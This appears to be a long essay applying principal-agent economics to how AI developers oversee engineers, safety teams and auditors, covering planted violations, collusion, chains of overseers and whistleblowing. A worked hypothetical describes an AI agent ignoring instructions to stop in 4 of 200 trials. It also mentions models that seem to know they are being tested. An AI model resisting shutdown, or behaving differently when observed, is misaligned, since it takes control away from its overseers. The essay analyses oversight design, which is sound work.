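| Ten examples of | Likely result for an idle team | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Team records | Ten complete files | Whether anyone did the work |
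| Repeated checks | An 18% chance of finding at least one missed violation | Idleness, when violations are rare |
| Planted violations | Ten missed plants | Poor work on kinds of violation that the auditor didn't plant |

Repeating checks works well only when violations are common. At a violation rate of 2%, an auditor has to re-examine 50 runs on average to find one violation that an idle team missed, which costs 100 at k = 2. With ten planted violations, the auditor could identify the idle team almost immediately. Planted violations also make reading worth more to the analyst than filing. If they are in 5% of runs, an hour of reading is worth 0.1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.1, more than twice what a complete file earns.

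The auditor can learn what engineers are actually doing, including things nobody expected, only by repeating the team's checks. A sensible auditor would repeat a few of them thoroughly to learn which violations occur, then plant similar ones to test the team. Records are useful for finding out what happened to a case after the team flagged it, or which runs nobody was assigned to check. They are poor evidence of effort, and become worse once the team knows its score depends on them.

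### Why the board shouldn't do the checking itself

The board might consider monitoring directly instead of hiring a monitor that needs so much encouragement. Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, compared a principal who monitors an agent directly with one who hires a supervisor to do it. In the model, the principal and the supervisor have the same monitoring technology, neither can commit in advance to monitoring, and only the party that monitors sees the result. Strausz found that the principal still does better by hiring the supervisor, for two reasons.

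He calls the first the incentive effect, meaning that the principal can regulate incentives better. In the running example, suppose the engineer's penalty of 10 is a lost bonus, which the board keeps after a catch, and leave aside the harm from untested runs. A board that does its own checking then gains 10 per catch, so engineers skip 1/10 = 10% of tests. The board can't change that reward without changing the engineers' bonus, but if it hires a team, it can set the two separately. With the same bonus and a reward to the team of 50 per catch, engineers would skip 2% of tests.

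The second is the commitment effect. If only the board sees the results, it could falsely claim to have caught a violation and keep the bonus. Engineers who suspect this won't trust a promise of large bonuses for clean runs. Rahman notes a related temptation, since a principal who pays the worker itself gains nothing by verifying that the worker has earned the money. A supervisor who doesn't pay the bonus has no such motive to withhold it, so using one lets the board credibly promise wages that it otherwise could not.

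Both effects have limits. As Rahman points out, Strausz assumes that the supervisor's findings are hard evidence. A safety team with a reward of 50 per catch and only soft evidence would have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Strausz also allows for collusion between supervisor and agent, which limits the rewards the principal can use. This limit weakens the commitment effect, but the principal still benefits from delegating.

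In *Delegation as Commitment*, Mookherjee analyses a similar problem in tax collection. The public can verify the totals of a government's audit policy but not how it divides its audits among taxpayers, so the government can commit only to the totals. If it delegates the policy to a manager whose pay depends on those totals, it can do as well as if it could commit to the whole policy. It can't do as well by keeping control and promising the same totals itself.

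The board also has to commit to planting violations, because once a team is checking every run it should, the board could save money by secretly stopping. In this case the team would soon notice, because it learns about each plant shortly afterwards. If it expects a plant in one of every 20 runs on average, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is only 0.6%. Giving an auditor a fixed quota of violations to plant would remove the incentive to stop.

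### Sharing the bonus between staff and monitor

The board also has to decide how to divide its money between the people who do the work and the people above them. *The Allocation of Incentives in Multilayered Organizations* (Deserranno, Caria and colleagues, 2025) provides the best field evidence, from an experiment with a large public health organisation in Sierra Leone. The researchers introduced a payment of 2,000 leones per household visit in 372 teams, each with seven to ten health workers and one supervisor. In some teams the health worker who made the visit received the whole payment, in some the supervisor did, and in others they shared it equally.

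Splitting the payment equally between workers and supervisors produced 61% more visits than giving it all to one side, and only the shared payment improved health services and health outcomes overall. Deserranno and colleagues give two explanations. First, each side's effort accomplishes much more when the other is also trying. Second, side payments between workers and supervisors were limited, so they could not easily make up for an uneven split. In a 2022 draft, Deserranno and colleagues used a model fitted to the results to calculate that the best split would give 59% to the worker and 41% to the supervisor.

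Part of this should also apply to AI developers. A safety team can check more runs if engineers label them clearly and answer questions promptly, but engineers have little reason to do so if only the team is rewarded. A bonus shared by the team and the engineers for complete, readable logs could lower c by making checking easier. Halving c in the two-party game reduced violations from 50% to 25%.

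However, sharing a bonus for clean results would be a mistake. The supervisors in Sierra Leone were helping to produce something that everyone wanted, and the researchers counted visits by asking households, but a safety team sometimes has to report that the work was bad. Suppose the board pays both the engineer and the team 1 for every run that ends without a finding. The team then loses 1 whenever it catches a violation, so the value of a catch falls from 2 to 1, which is the cost of a check. The violation rate at which checking breaks even therefore rises from 50% to 100%. If the board wants to reward both sides for safe runs, it should base the bonus on a measure that neither controls, such as how many of the tests an auditor can reproduce.

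## Whether one more overseer helps

Planted violations, repeated checks and fixed audit rates all depend on an auditor to carry them out. The auditor also has costs, and nobody sees its effort. The argument for hiring it therefore seems to require someone to check the auditor, and then someone to check that checker.

### Where the chain ends

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who would guard the guards. Many societies enforce their rules reasonably well, even though enforcement looks impossible if every guard needs a guard, since "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Hurwicz describes several ways the chain of guards can end.

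The chain of overseers can end with a device that needs no guard, such as the spikes that slash a driver's tyres at the wrong exit of a car park. It can also end with people whose own standards rule out corruption and who have the power to stop it in others. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks they exist but are rare. Failing that, the people who bear the harm can be the final overseers. For example, if the officials who supervise the police are elected, voters can vote them out, and voters have their own reason to want protection.

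Ambition sometimes motivates overseers as well. Hurwicz tells of an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials eventually set up a sting operation. The officials were unelected, but the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

Hurwicz also suggests arranging the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. This works if being watched always makes a guard honest, but that assumption is in doubt. If guard 3 is asleep, guard 2 can safely sleep too, and so can guard 1, which leaves no one watching guard 3.

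Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, reach a similar conclusion about circles. In their model, a lead engineer manages a team in which what people learn from their own work helps them judge their colleagues' work. The lead wants a pay scheme under which everyone works, whatever they expect the others to do. The cheapest such scheme is a chain. The lead starts with the person whose work is closest to her own expertise, because she can judge it best without help. That person then works regardless of what the others do, so the lead can use their report to judge the next person, and so on. A circle can cost less, because it also uses what junior people know about their seniors, but it may have a second equilibrium in which people shirk.

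This suggests starting oversight with what the board can verify itself and extending it from there. But the lead in the model assigns too much work close to her own expertise, where monitoring is easy. A board could likewise end up overseeing mainly the risks it already understands.

A chain of overseers can also run out of evidence. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) gives the example of an athlete's blood, stored in two samples for two agencies to test. The second agency can report anything, since no blood remains to check its report against. The first agency knows that the second report won't depend on the truth, so it has no reason to be honest either. The same thing happens with 1,000 samples if each test uses one up. No system of rewards can prevent this unless some testers care about the truth itself.

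People can check a mathematical proof any number of times, unlike evidence that degrades or disappears. Strulovici shows that when rechecking is always possible, rewards can keep selfish investigators honest if they go to those whose reports later findings confirm. The chain of investigators then doesn't have to end. An AI developer can help by keeping complete logs and the exact version of each model it tested. If it overwrites these records, the last person to examine them can give a false report that nobody can check.

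### Overseers who can dismiss each other

Strulovici's investigators never face a moment when the truth comes out by itself. A board at least sees whether a project succeeded, and this can make a short chain work. Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, an unfinished working paper about government, ask how many overseers such a chain should have. At an AI developer, their model with two overseers would run as follows:

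1. An engineer sees whether a project is easy or hard, and chooses full or low effort.
2. The safety lead can pay c₁ to investigate. With probability e₁, this reveals both the engineer's effort and the difficulty of the project. The safety lead then keeps or dismisses the engineer.
3. The head of audit sees that decision and can pay c₂ to investigate. This succeeds with probability e₂ if the safety lead learned the facts, and with a lower probability, e₂∅, if not. The head of audit then keeps or dismisses the safety lead.
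4. The project succeeds or fails. The board sees the result and the dismissals, and keeps or dismisses the head of audit.

The overseers care only about keeping their posts and avoiding the work of investigating. The engineer also gains from low effort. The board cannot see effort, difficulty or whether anyone investigated.

Suppose half of all projects are easy (π = 0.5). With full effort, an easy project succeeds 70% of the time and a hard one 20%. Low effort halves both rates, and the engineer values the effort saved at 2. With no overseers, the board can keep the engineer after a success and dismiss them after a failure. On a hard project, full effort raises the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, so the engineer must value the post at 2/0.1 = 20 or more to make full effort. With overseers, a less valuable post might be enough to get the same effort.

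Landa and Le Bihan find that overseers do not investigate if they already know the result. The board can judge an overseer only by the result and the dismissals, so an overseer who has seen the result can tell which decision is safest without investigating. The engineer then works exactly as hard as with no overseers, and the board gains nothing by paying the overseers.

This is a problem for auditors who arrive after a release has gone well, but some late audits are still useful. The auditor in the running example works after the release and still has a reason to look for violations, because the board pays for those the auditor can prove. Landa and Le Bihan's board, by contrast, sees only decisions and no evidence.

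### Why one overseer is not enough

If the safety lead has to decide before the result is known, the board can give the lead a reason to investigate. It does this by keeping the lead only if they kept the engineer and the project succeeded, or dismissed the engineer and the project failed. The reverse rule can also work. Under any other rule, one decision is at least as good for the lead as the other, whatever an investigation finds, so the lead has no reason to investigate.

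But suppose the safety lead finds that the engineer worked at full effort on a hard project. The project will still fail 80% of the time, so the safety lead dismisses the engineer. Knowing this, the engineer does not put full effort into hard projects. No amount of pay for either of them fixes this, because the rule that makes the safety lead investigate also determines whom the safety lead dismisses. At best, the board gets full effort only on easy projects. It could have had full effort on both kinds with no overseer, if it could afford to make the engineer's post worth 20.

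A second overseer separates these two incentives. The board now applies its prediction rule to the head of audit. The head of audit keeps the safety lead after learning that the engineer worked fully on an easy project. In every other case, including when the investigation reveals nothing, the head of audit expects failure and dismisses the safety lead. These decisions do not depend on whether the safety lead kept or dismissed the engineer, so the safety lead can keep engineers who worked and dismiss those who did not, on both easy and hard projects.

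The safety lead still has a reason to investigate because finding the facts makes it easier for the head of audit to find them too. Let c₁ = 1, e₁ = e₂ = 0.8 and e₂∅ = 0.3. The safety lead's chance of keeping the post is

0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 35%

with an investigation and 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% without one. An investigation costs 1 and raises this chance by 20 percentage points, so the post has to be worth at least

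c₁ / (e₁(e₂ − e₂∅)π) = 1 / (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

The next table changes only how well the head of audit can do without the safety lead's help.

| Head of audit's chance of learning the facts alone (e₂∅) | Safety lead keeps post after investigating | Safety lead keeps post without investigating | Value the post needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 0% | 3.1 |
| 30% | 35% | 15% | 5 |
| 50% | 37% | 25% | 8.3 |
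| 70% | 39% | 35% | 25 |

If the head of audit can learn the facts alone, the safety lead has less reason to look. This is another way an upper tier can crowd out the one below. But the head of audit's post must have a higher value when e₂∅ is low, so the board can't simply choose the auditor who depends most on the safety lead.

### What the result depends on

The safety lead in this equilibrium has no reason of their own to dismiss a lazy engineer or keep a hard-working one, because their chance of keeping the post is the same either way. Landa and Le Bihan assume that the lead then follows the rule that motivates the engineer. If the lead even slightly dislikes dismissing people, they will keep everyone, and the engineer can slack. But a slight preference for rewarding good work is enough to make the lead follow the rule. The model may therefore need an intervenor after all, although one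 with much weaker principles than Hurwicz had in mind.

The safety lead also loses the job after every hard project, even when everyone has worked. In the example, this happens half the time, and bad luck in the head of audit's investigation raises total dismissals to 65%. The model leaves out the cost of finding and training a replacement. A real developer would soon struggle to hire anyone competent, and those who took the job might avoid hard projects.

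The head of audit investigates only if the result is hard to guess. If full effort succeeds more than half the time even on hard projects, the head of audit can predict success without investigating, and everyone in the chain stops working. This is another problem for safety work, because most training runs end without a visible incident whether or not anyone tested them, so the head of audit could safely predict "no incident" every time. The board could avoid this by paying much more for correctly predicting a rare failure, but in this model it can only keep or dismiss people. The board could also judge overseers by how they handle planted violations, as in Rahman's scheme.

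Most auditors can't dismiss anyone, so Landa and Le Bihan also consider auditors who only report to the board, which then decides whether to keep the engineer. One such auditor doesn't help get full effort on both kinds of project, because the engineer's post must still be worth as much as with no auditor. Two auditors can help. If investigations always succeed, the engineer's post must be worth 5.7 and each auditor's 2, for a total of 9.7. With two overseers who can dismiss people, and e₂∅ still at 0.3, the total is 9.9. If full effort succeeds on 80% of easy projects instead of 70%, the total is lower with the two overseers (8.2) than with the two auditors (9.0).

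Neither arrangement is clearly better in the example, and the paper states its results on auditors without proving them. It does show that a second check can be worthwhile where a single one isn't, but I would not choose between overseers and auditors on this basis.

### Losing control along the chain

Landa and Le Bihan put one person in each tier and set aside the problem that a busy supervisor loses track of subordinates. Economists have studied that problem since 1967, when Oliver Williamson published a model described in *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009). Williamson drew on psychology experiments in which people lost information as they passed it along, though each believed they had passed on everything important. If 90% of what the board intends survives each step down the hierarchy, 81% survives two steps and 73% survives three. If only 80% survives each step, 51% survives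 three.

Firms accept this loss because each manager can oversee only so many people, so a growing firm needs more layers. Suppose each manager oversees four people, production workers earn 1, pay rises by half with each step up, and a unit of output sells for 3. If 80% survives each step, a firm with two layers makes a profit of 4.1 and a firm with three makes 6.5, but a firm with four loses 2.1. If 90% survives, the best number of layers is six. A small change in how much survives each step can therefore greatly change the best number of layers.

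In Williamson's model, an extra overseer above the same workers adds no output, only a salary and another step at which some of what the top intends is lost. The overseer can help only if the two new links together work better than the one they replace. Suppose only 60% of what a board intends gets through to its safety team. If the board puts an auditor in between and 90% survives each of the two new steps, 81% gets through. If 75% survives each step, only 56% gets through, so the board pays for an auditor and gets a worse result than before.

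Williamson took the loss at each step as given. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), Calvo and Wellisz make it depend on how supervision works. They find that the height of the hierarchy may limit the size of the firm if employees can tell when someone is monitoring them, but sets no limit if they cannot.

To see why, suppose people work only while someone is watching, and a supervisor who works all week can watch a subordinate for 80% of it. The subordinate then works 80% of the week, so the next person down is watched for 64% of it, and the one after that for 51%. With surprise checks, effort doesn't have to fall at each level. In the running example, random checks on 21% of runs were enough to make every engineer comply. The same rate would keep overseers working if they had as much to gain from shirking and as much to lose from getting caught as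 the engineers do. But the argument depends on supervisors reporting what they find, which Mookherjee points out is an assumption in Calvo and Wellisz.

*Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) combines these earlier models and lets the firm choose its number of tiers and the pay and effort at each. Even in the best arrangement, effort falls from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. Qian also finds that as the hierarchy grows without better technology, top managers work harder and workers at the bottom do less. A board that deals mainly with senior people could therefore overestimate how hard the analysts who read the logs work.

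None of these models shows how much is lost at an actual company. Mookherjee wrote in 2009 that economists had not yet fully explained Williamson's losses in terms of incentives, so percentages like those above are only illustrations.

### When another tier pays for itself

In the example from Landa and Le Bihan's model, the engineer's post had to be worth 20 without overseers. With two overseers, it needs to be worth only 2.5, because the safety lead detects low effort 80% of the time. The safety lead's post must be worth 5 and, if c₂ is also 1, the head of audit's must be worth 7.1. The three posts total 14.6, which is less than 20, so the board does better with the two overseers. If the engineer gained 1 from low effort instead of 2, the totals would be 10 without overseers and 13.4 with them, and the board would do better to judge the engineer by results.

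A third overseer with the same costs and abilities as the others would not be worth hiring. The board would apply its prediction rule to the new overseer, so the head of audit could keep the safety lead after hard projects too. The safety lead's post would then need to be worth only 2.5 instead of 5, and the head of audit's 5.7 instead of 7.1. But the third post would have to be worth 16.7, far more than the 3.9 saved on the other two. The new overseer would be worth hiring only if it could investigate for less than about a quarter of what the others spend.

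An underpaid overseer at the top can be worse than none. If the board creates the third post but pays too little to give the new overseer enough reason to investigate, what happens to the head of audit no longer depends on the facts, so the head of audit stops investigating too. The safety lead then also stops, and the engineer returns to low effort.

Higher checking costs also weaken the case for extra tiers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) predicts that highly capable AI agents will be costly to monitor, especially if they work at superhuman speed and scale. If each overseer's investigation cost 2 instead of 1, their posts would have to be worth a combined 24.3, more than the 20 needed to motivate the engineer by results alone. A board that can't rely on results, because the harm it fears is rare or slow to appear, would have to make checking cheaper. Better logs and software that flags suspicious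 runs could do this at both tiers, which an additional overseer can't.

The board should also ask what a new overseer will look at. A committee that reads the auditor's summary costs money and adds another step where information can get lost. Having someone repeat the tests on a few runs could expose a false report, but the committee would need the original logs, a budget for the tests and at least one member who can understand the results.

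## Collusion, dependence and withheld reports

A safety team can carry out every required check and still leave the board uninformed by withholding what it finds. The running example has assumed that a team reports every skipped test it finds, because it earns r = 2 for a report and nothing for staying silent. But the engineer has a lot to lose from a report, and may be able to make silence worth more to the team than reporting.

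The remedies for lazy monitoring do little to stop a team from withholding findings. Such a team may have spent hours in the logs, so its records of effort are genuine. It can also pass a test with planted violations. An analyst who finds a skipped test can ask the engineer about it before reporting it. If the engineer did run the test, they will say so, and the analyst will realise that the violation was planted. The analyst can then report the planted violations and withhold the real ones.

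### The price of silence

In 1986 Jean Tirole published what became economists' standard model of collusion between a supervisor and the person supervised. Baliga sets out a simpler version that Tirole published in 1992. A principal wants a supplier to do a job that costs the supplier either 10 or 20, and only the supplier knows which. To be sure of getting the job done, the principal has to offer 20, so a low-cost supplier makes a profit of 10. A supervisor sometimes finds proof that the cost is low. If the supervisor shows the proof to the principal, the principal pays only 10, so the supplier would pay the supervisor up to 10 to withhold it.

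Favours usually lose some of their value before they reach the supervisor, because the supplier has to disguise them. Let h be the share that remains. The principal then has to pay the supervisor at least h × 10 for the proof. If h is 30%, the principal pays 3, saves 10 and is 7 better off. If half of all jobs are cheap and the supervisor finds proof for half of those, the average cost of a job falls from 20 to 18.25. If h is 100%, the principal gains nothing from the supervisor, because it has to pay out everything it saves.

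In the running example, a report costs the engineer F = 10, so the team prefers to report only if

r > h × F.

At h = 30%, silence is worth 3 to the team and a report is worth 2, so the team keeps quiet. The engineer is less likely to offer cash than a favor, such as praising an analyst to a manager who decides promotions or answering the team's questions faster next time. The team may also gain from an on-time release, for instance if its members own shares in the company, and then nobody has to offer it anything to stay quiet.

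The next table shows how the two-party game changes when such deals are possible. A team that keeps quiet also lets the run go ahead.

| Case | Check rate p | Violation rate q | Reports to the board, per 100 runs | Untested runs that go ahead, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2, no deals possible | 20% | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| r = 2, engineer offers the team just over 2 | 30% | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| r = 2, team holds out for 3 | 20% | 33% | 0 | 33 |
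| r just over 3 | 20% | 33% | 6.7 | 26.7 |

In the second row, an engineer who is caught gives up 2/0.3 = 6.7 in exchange for the team's silence, which is less than the penalty of 10. Because engineers lose less when caught, the team can check up to 30% of runs before engineers stop skipping tests. This team does 50% more checking than the honest team but reports nothing to the board.

In the third row, the team takes the largest favours the engineer is willing to give. Fewer untested runs go ahead than with an honest team, because the favours give the team more reason to check than the board's reward does. The board does best by offering a reward slightly above 3 itself. The team then has the same reason to check, and it also stops the untested runs it catches.

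A harsher penalty makes the problem worse. If F doubles to 20, silence is worth 6, and the board has to triple the team's original reward to get honest reports. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, make this point about auditors and managers, and conclude that the principal shouldn't aim for maximum deterrence even if punishments are unlimited and audits are free. With a milder penalty of 6, silence would be worth only 1.8 and the team would report at r = 2, but it would have to check a third of runs to keep engineers from always skipping.

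The board should sometimes tolerate a little collusion. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, study a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so must reward both for refusing a bribe. Suppose one analyst in ten would accept a favour. Raising the reward r from 2 to 3 costs the board an extra 1 on every catch, and nine times out of ten the money goes to someone who would have reported anyway. Each additional report therefore costs the board 10 in extra rewards. That is worth paying to stop an untested run that would do 20 units of harm, but not to correct a minor lapse.

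### An occasional outside audit

In their 1993 model, Kofman and Lawarree give shareholders free internal auditors, who may collude with the manager, and paid external auditors, who never collude. The best contract may combine internal auditors with random external audits. Will (1998) explains in *External vs Internal Monitors* that the external auditor is there to keep the internal one independent and doesn't replace it as a source of information.

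The running example shows how few audits this can take. Suppose an outsider re-examines a share a of runs, including those that the team has checked, and the team pays L = 20 if the outsider finds a violation it concealed. The engineer now offers less for silence, since the outsider may expose the skipped test anyway. The team prefers to report if

r > h(1 − a)F − aL.

With the usual numbers this becomes 2 > 3(1 − a) − 20a, which holds when a is above 4.3%. So an outsider who re-examines 5% of runs, at a cost of 10 per 100 runs, is enough to make the team report. The same outsider would do little to deter engineers directly, because they gain 2 by skipping the test and a 5% chance of getting caught is an expected penalty of only 0.5.

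All this assumes that the outsider can't be bought.

### When the monitor can forge evidence

In Tirole's model, the supervisor looks for private information about the agent's costs, and can hide proof but can't invent it. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, finds that with the same kind of evidence, collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor instead monitors what the agent does. A likely reason is that rewards for catching misconduct cost little to promise. If no engineer skips a test, the board never has to pay the reward, but it would have to keep paying for reports of low-cost jobs, which turn up however honest the suppliers are.

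If the evidence is soft, a reward large enough to stop the team hiding violations also gives it a reason to invent them. The team could threaten an innocent engineer with a false report, and the engineer would give up as much as 10 to avoid it. Angelucci and Russo (2012) point out in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* that extortion punishes people who worked, whereas collusion reduces the punishment for people who shirked.

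They find that a supervisor with soft evidence can still be useful, but only if the principal appoints the supervisor before the agent acts. A supervisor who arrives afterwards can't change what the agent did, and so makes whichever report pays the most. One who is there from the start can promise the agent fair treatment, and if the principal pays both supervisor and agent when the project succeeds, the supervisor wants the agent to work and so has a reason to keep that promise.

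For an AI developer, this means that a safety team working alongside the engineers gives more useful impressions of how a model behaved than an auditor who arrives after the release. But Angelucci and Russo's solution needs a visible result that reflects effort, and a release rarely provides one.

Baliga's solution is to have the supervisor and the supervised party report to the principal separately. In the supplier example, the supplier knows whether the supervisor has discovered the low cost. If both report a low cost, the supplier gets 10 and the supervisor 3. If both report that the supervisor learned nothing, the supplier gets 20 and the supervisor nothing. If their reports differ, neither gets anything. A supervisor who invents a low cost gains nothing, because the supplier won't confirm it. The two could agree to hide a real low cost, but the supplier would have to spend the whole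 10 it gained to make up for the supervisor's lost 3.

The principal saves money whenever the two disagree, so it might bribe one of them to lie. Baliga prevents this by making the principal forfeit a large sum after a disagreement.

A developer could apply the idea by having an engineer and a safety analyst who watched the same test describe it separately before they talk. It shouldn't tie their pay to whether the descriptions match, because two honest people often disagree about whether a model was being evasive. If they lost pay for disagreeing, they would learn to write bland descriptions that were sure to match.

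### Insiders and outsiders

An insider usually knows more than an outsider and gets more cooperation. Will leaves this advantage aside and compares only their incentives to investigate. In her model, a company needs to restructure if its situation is bad and otherwise stay as it is. It can ask an employee to find out whether the situation is bad, or hire a consultant who isn't affected either way. The company does better with the consultant if restructuring would hurt the employee. It does better with the employee if the employee would also benefit from restructuring in bad times, because an employee who wants the right answer needs less pay to look for it.

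Will suggests that insiders are therefore better at spotting external problems, such as a change in what customers want, and outsiders at spotting internal ones, such as overstaffing. Similarly, a safety team should be a good judge of whether a newly published attack works on its company's models, but would be a poor judge of whether the company needs a safety team that large.

When nobody can verify the findings, however, the insider is always at least as good as the outside consultant, presumably because a consultant with no stake in the answer and no fear of contradiction will report whatever pays best. A board that can't check the opinion it receives may be better off asking someone who will be affected by the outcome.

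Outside monitors also stop being independent if they need the company's business. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, by Short and Toffel, reviews studies of financial auditors, auditors for government programmes and inspectors of factory working conditions. Monitors tended to be more lenient if they had a long relationship with the firm, could sell it other services, faced more competition, were paid directly by the firm or had less training. Competition may have this effect because firms look for a lenient monitor.

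Short and Toffel recommend rotating monitors. Rotation loses some of what a monitor has learned about a firm, but the replacement can still be experienced. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014) found that the strictest supply-chain audits came from experienced and highly trained auditors, and from teams that included women. Testing models at six companies is likely to make an evaluator more useful than testing six models at the same company.

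### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 factories, run with the state's pollution regulator.

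About half of the factories, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

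Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, but repeat measurements found that 59% were. Auditors reported that 73% of factories were just under the limit, when only 19% were. An honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than most factories paid, so some auditors probably reported readings without measuring anything.

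The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors can't fully explain this, since some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied.

Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a factory exceeded it by less than half. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to pollute less, even if auditors reported their emissions honestly.

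The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and report as they had before. A reputation for leniency would still win them business if they weren't assigned at random. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but no randomly chosen group went without it for comparison.

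The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

The pollution-audit experiment by Duflo and colleagues is the strongest evidence available that the same monitors will report truthfully under some incentives and not others. AI developers could copy much of its design for outside evaluators, with a pool that collects fees, assigns evaluators and pays for repeat tests. They couldn't do this for a safety team, because the company has to choose and pay its own staff. Learning a developer's systems also takes longer than sampling a chimney, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client. The biggest difference is probably that a college can repeat a pollution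 reading two weeks later, but nobody can check an evaluator's judgement that a model seemed to know it was in a test the same way.

### Going around the monitor

An employee who takes a concern to the board, a regulator or the press bypasses the middle tier. Such reports uncover much wrongdoing. *Mehr Whistleblowing, weniger Bilanzmanipulationen* (Halim, 2018) cites an Association of Certified Fraud Examiners survey of 2,410 frauds, in which tips exposed about 40% of the cases and employees supplied about half of the tips. The survey covers only discovered frauds, so tips must expose a smaller share of all frauds.

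Potential whistle-blowers also raise the bribe needed for silence. In the running example, an engineer can get at most 3 units of value to the team. That is enough to win over one analyst who would earn 2 for a report, but not two, who would need 4 between them. Baliga similarly suggests that collusion may become costlier as more people share the information. A developer could use this with little extra work by automatically sending every finding to a second person. That person wouldn't repeat the check, so the first analyst would have no excuse to check less.

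Whistle-blowing doesn't necessarily reduce violations, because the monitor responds to it. In Halim's model, a manager chooses the probability of falsifying the accounts, and an outside auditor chooses how much effort to put into the audit. The manager falsifies less if whistle-blowing makes exposure after the audit more likely. If it makes exposure before the audit more likely, the effect on falsification depends on how the auditor's costs rise with effort. Even where falsification doesn't fall, the company may gain from lower audit fees.

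The running example gives similar results. Suppose whistle-blowers expose 10% of skipped tests.

| When the exposure comes | Check rate p | Violation rate q | Untested runs that go ahead, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No whistle-blowing | 20% | 50% | 40 |
| Before the team decides whether to check | 11.1% | 52.6% | 42.1 |
| After the run, and only the engineer pays | 11.1% | 50% | 44.4 |
| After the run, and the team also pays L = 20 | 11.1% | 25% | 22.2 |

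In the second row, a tip stops the run and the team gets no credit for it. When no tip arrives, the team has slightly less reason to suspect a violation, so violations have to become more common before a check is worthwhile. In 1,000 runs, engineers skip 526 tests and whistle-blowers expose 53 of them. Half of the remaining 947 runs contain a violation, which is the rate at which the team breaks even on a check. It checks 11.1% of these runs.

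Whistle-blowing after the run works like an audit at a fixed rate. It reduces violations only if the team also has to answer for what it missed. In every version of the example, engineers would stop skipping tests if whistle-blowers exposed more than 20% of the skipped tests, and the team could then stop checking.

Siggelkow, Trockel and Dieterle (2018) put an internal auditor in the same position in *An inspection game of internal audit and the influence of whistle-blowing*. According to Halim's summary, their auditor works thoroughly less often when an employee might report the fraud, even though the board gives a careless auditor less credit for a fraud someone else exposed. Fraud may rise or fall if the employee reports with a fixed probability, but it can only rise if the employee decides whether to report.

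These models probably understate the value of whistle-blowers, because their auditors may be lazy but don't conceal what they find. An analyst who tells the board that a manager deleted a finding provides information that no amount of extra checking would have produced. The models are more useful as a warning that a board shouldn't open a reporting line and then ask less of its safety team.

### A safety lead who softens a finding

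Suppose a safety team is testing an AI agent that customers will leave running for days. A week before release, the agent ignores an instruction to stop in 4 of 200 trials. The safety lead has already lost two arguments with the executives this year and expects that after a third, they will stop inviting the lead to planning meetings. At those meetings, in six months, the company will decide how much access to give a far more capable model. So the lead's report to the board leaves out the number of failures, mentions that some instructions needed repeating, and recommends closer monitoring after release.

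Nobody has offered the lead anything, and the lead may care more about safety than anyone else in the building. The reasoning for softening the report isn't foolish. Suppose a blunt report would prevent 10 units of harm now but lower the lead's chance of preventing 100 units later from 40% to 20%. Softening the report would then allow 10 more units of harm now but prevent 20 more later, on average.

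The same calculation will give the same result in six months, since there will usually be a bigger decision further ahead. If the lead can keep influence only by never using it, that influence prevents nothing. The figures are also guesses by someone who would much rather avoid an argument, and nobody else can correct them without knowing about the finding. Meanwhile, the board learns to read the lead's mild wording as a sign that all is well. When the lead finally writes a blunt report, the board may ask why it never heard about earlier problems.

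It would be different if the lead reported all four failures and still recommended going ahead. Giving way on a recommendation to keep a good working relationship is ordinary office politics, and sometimes wise. But leaving out the number takes the decision away from the board, which might have been willing to delay the release or to protect the lead's place in the meetings.

A larger reward for reports wouldn't help much, because the lead isn't weighing the finding against money. A rule could help more if it required the lead to report every failure to stop to the board, with the raw results and in the words of the analyst who saw it. The lead would then lose no goodwill by passing it on, because the executives couldn't blame the lead for following the rule.

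But such a rule covers only the kinds of finding that someone anticipated, and it applies only to tests that the team runs. A lead who can no longer soften a result might postpone a test until after the release. The lead therefore shouldn't be the only person who decides which tests to run.

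## Who checks whom at frontier AI developers

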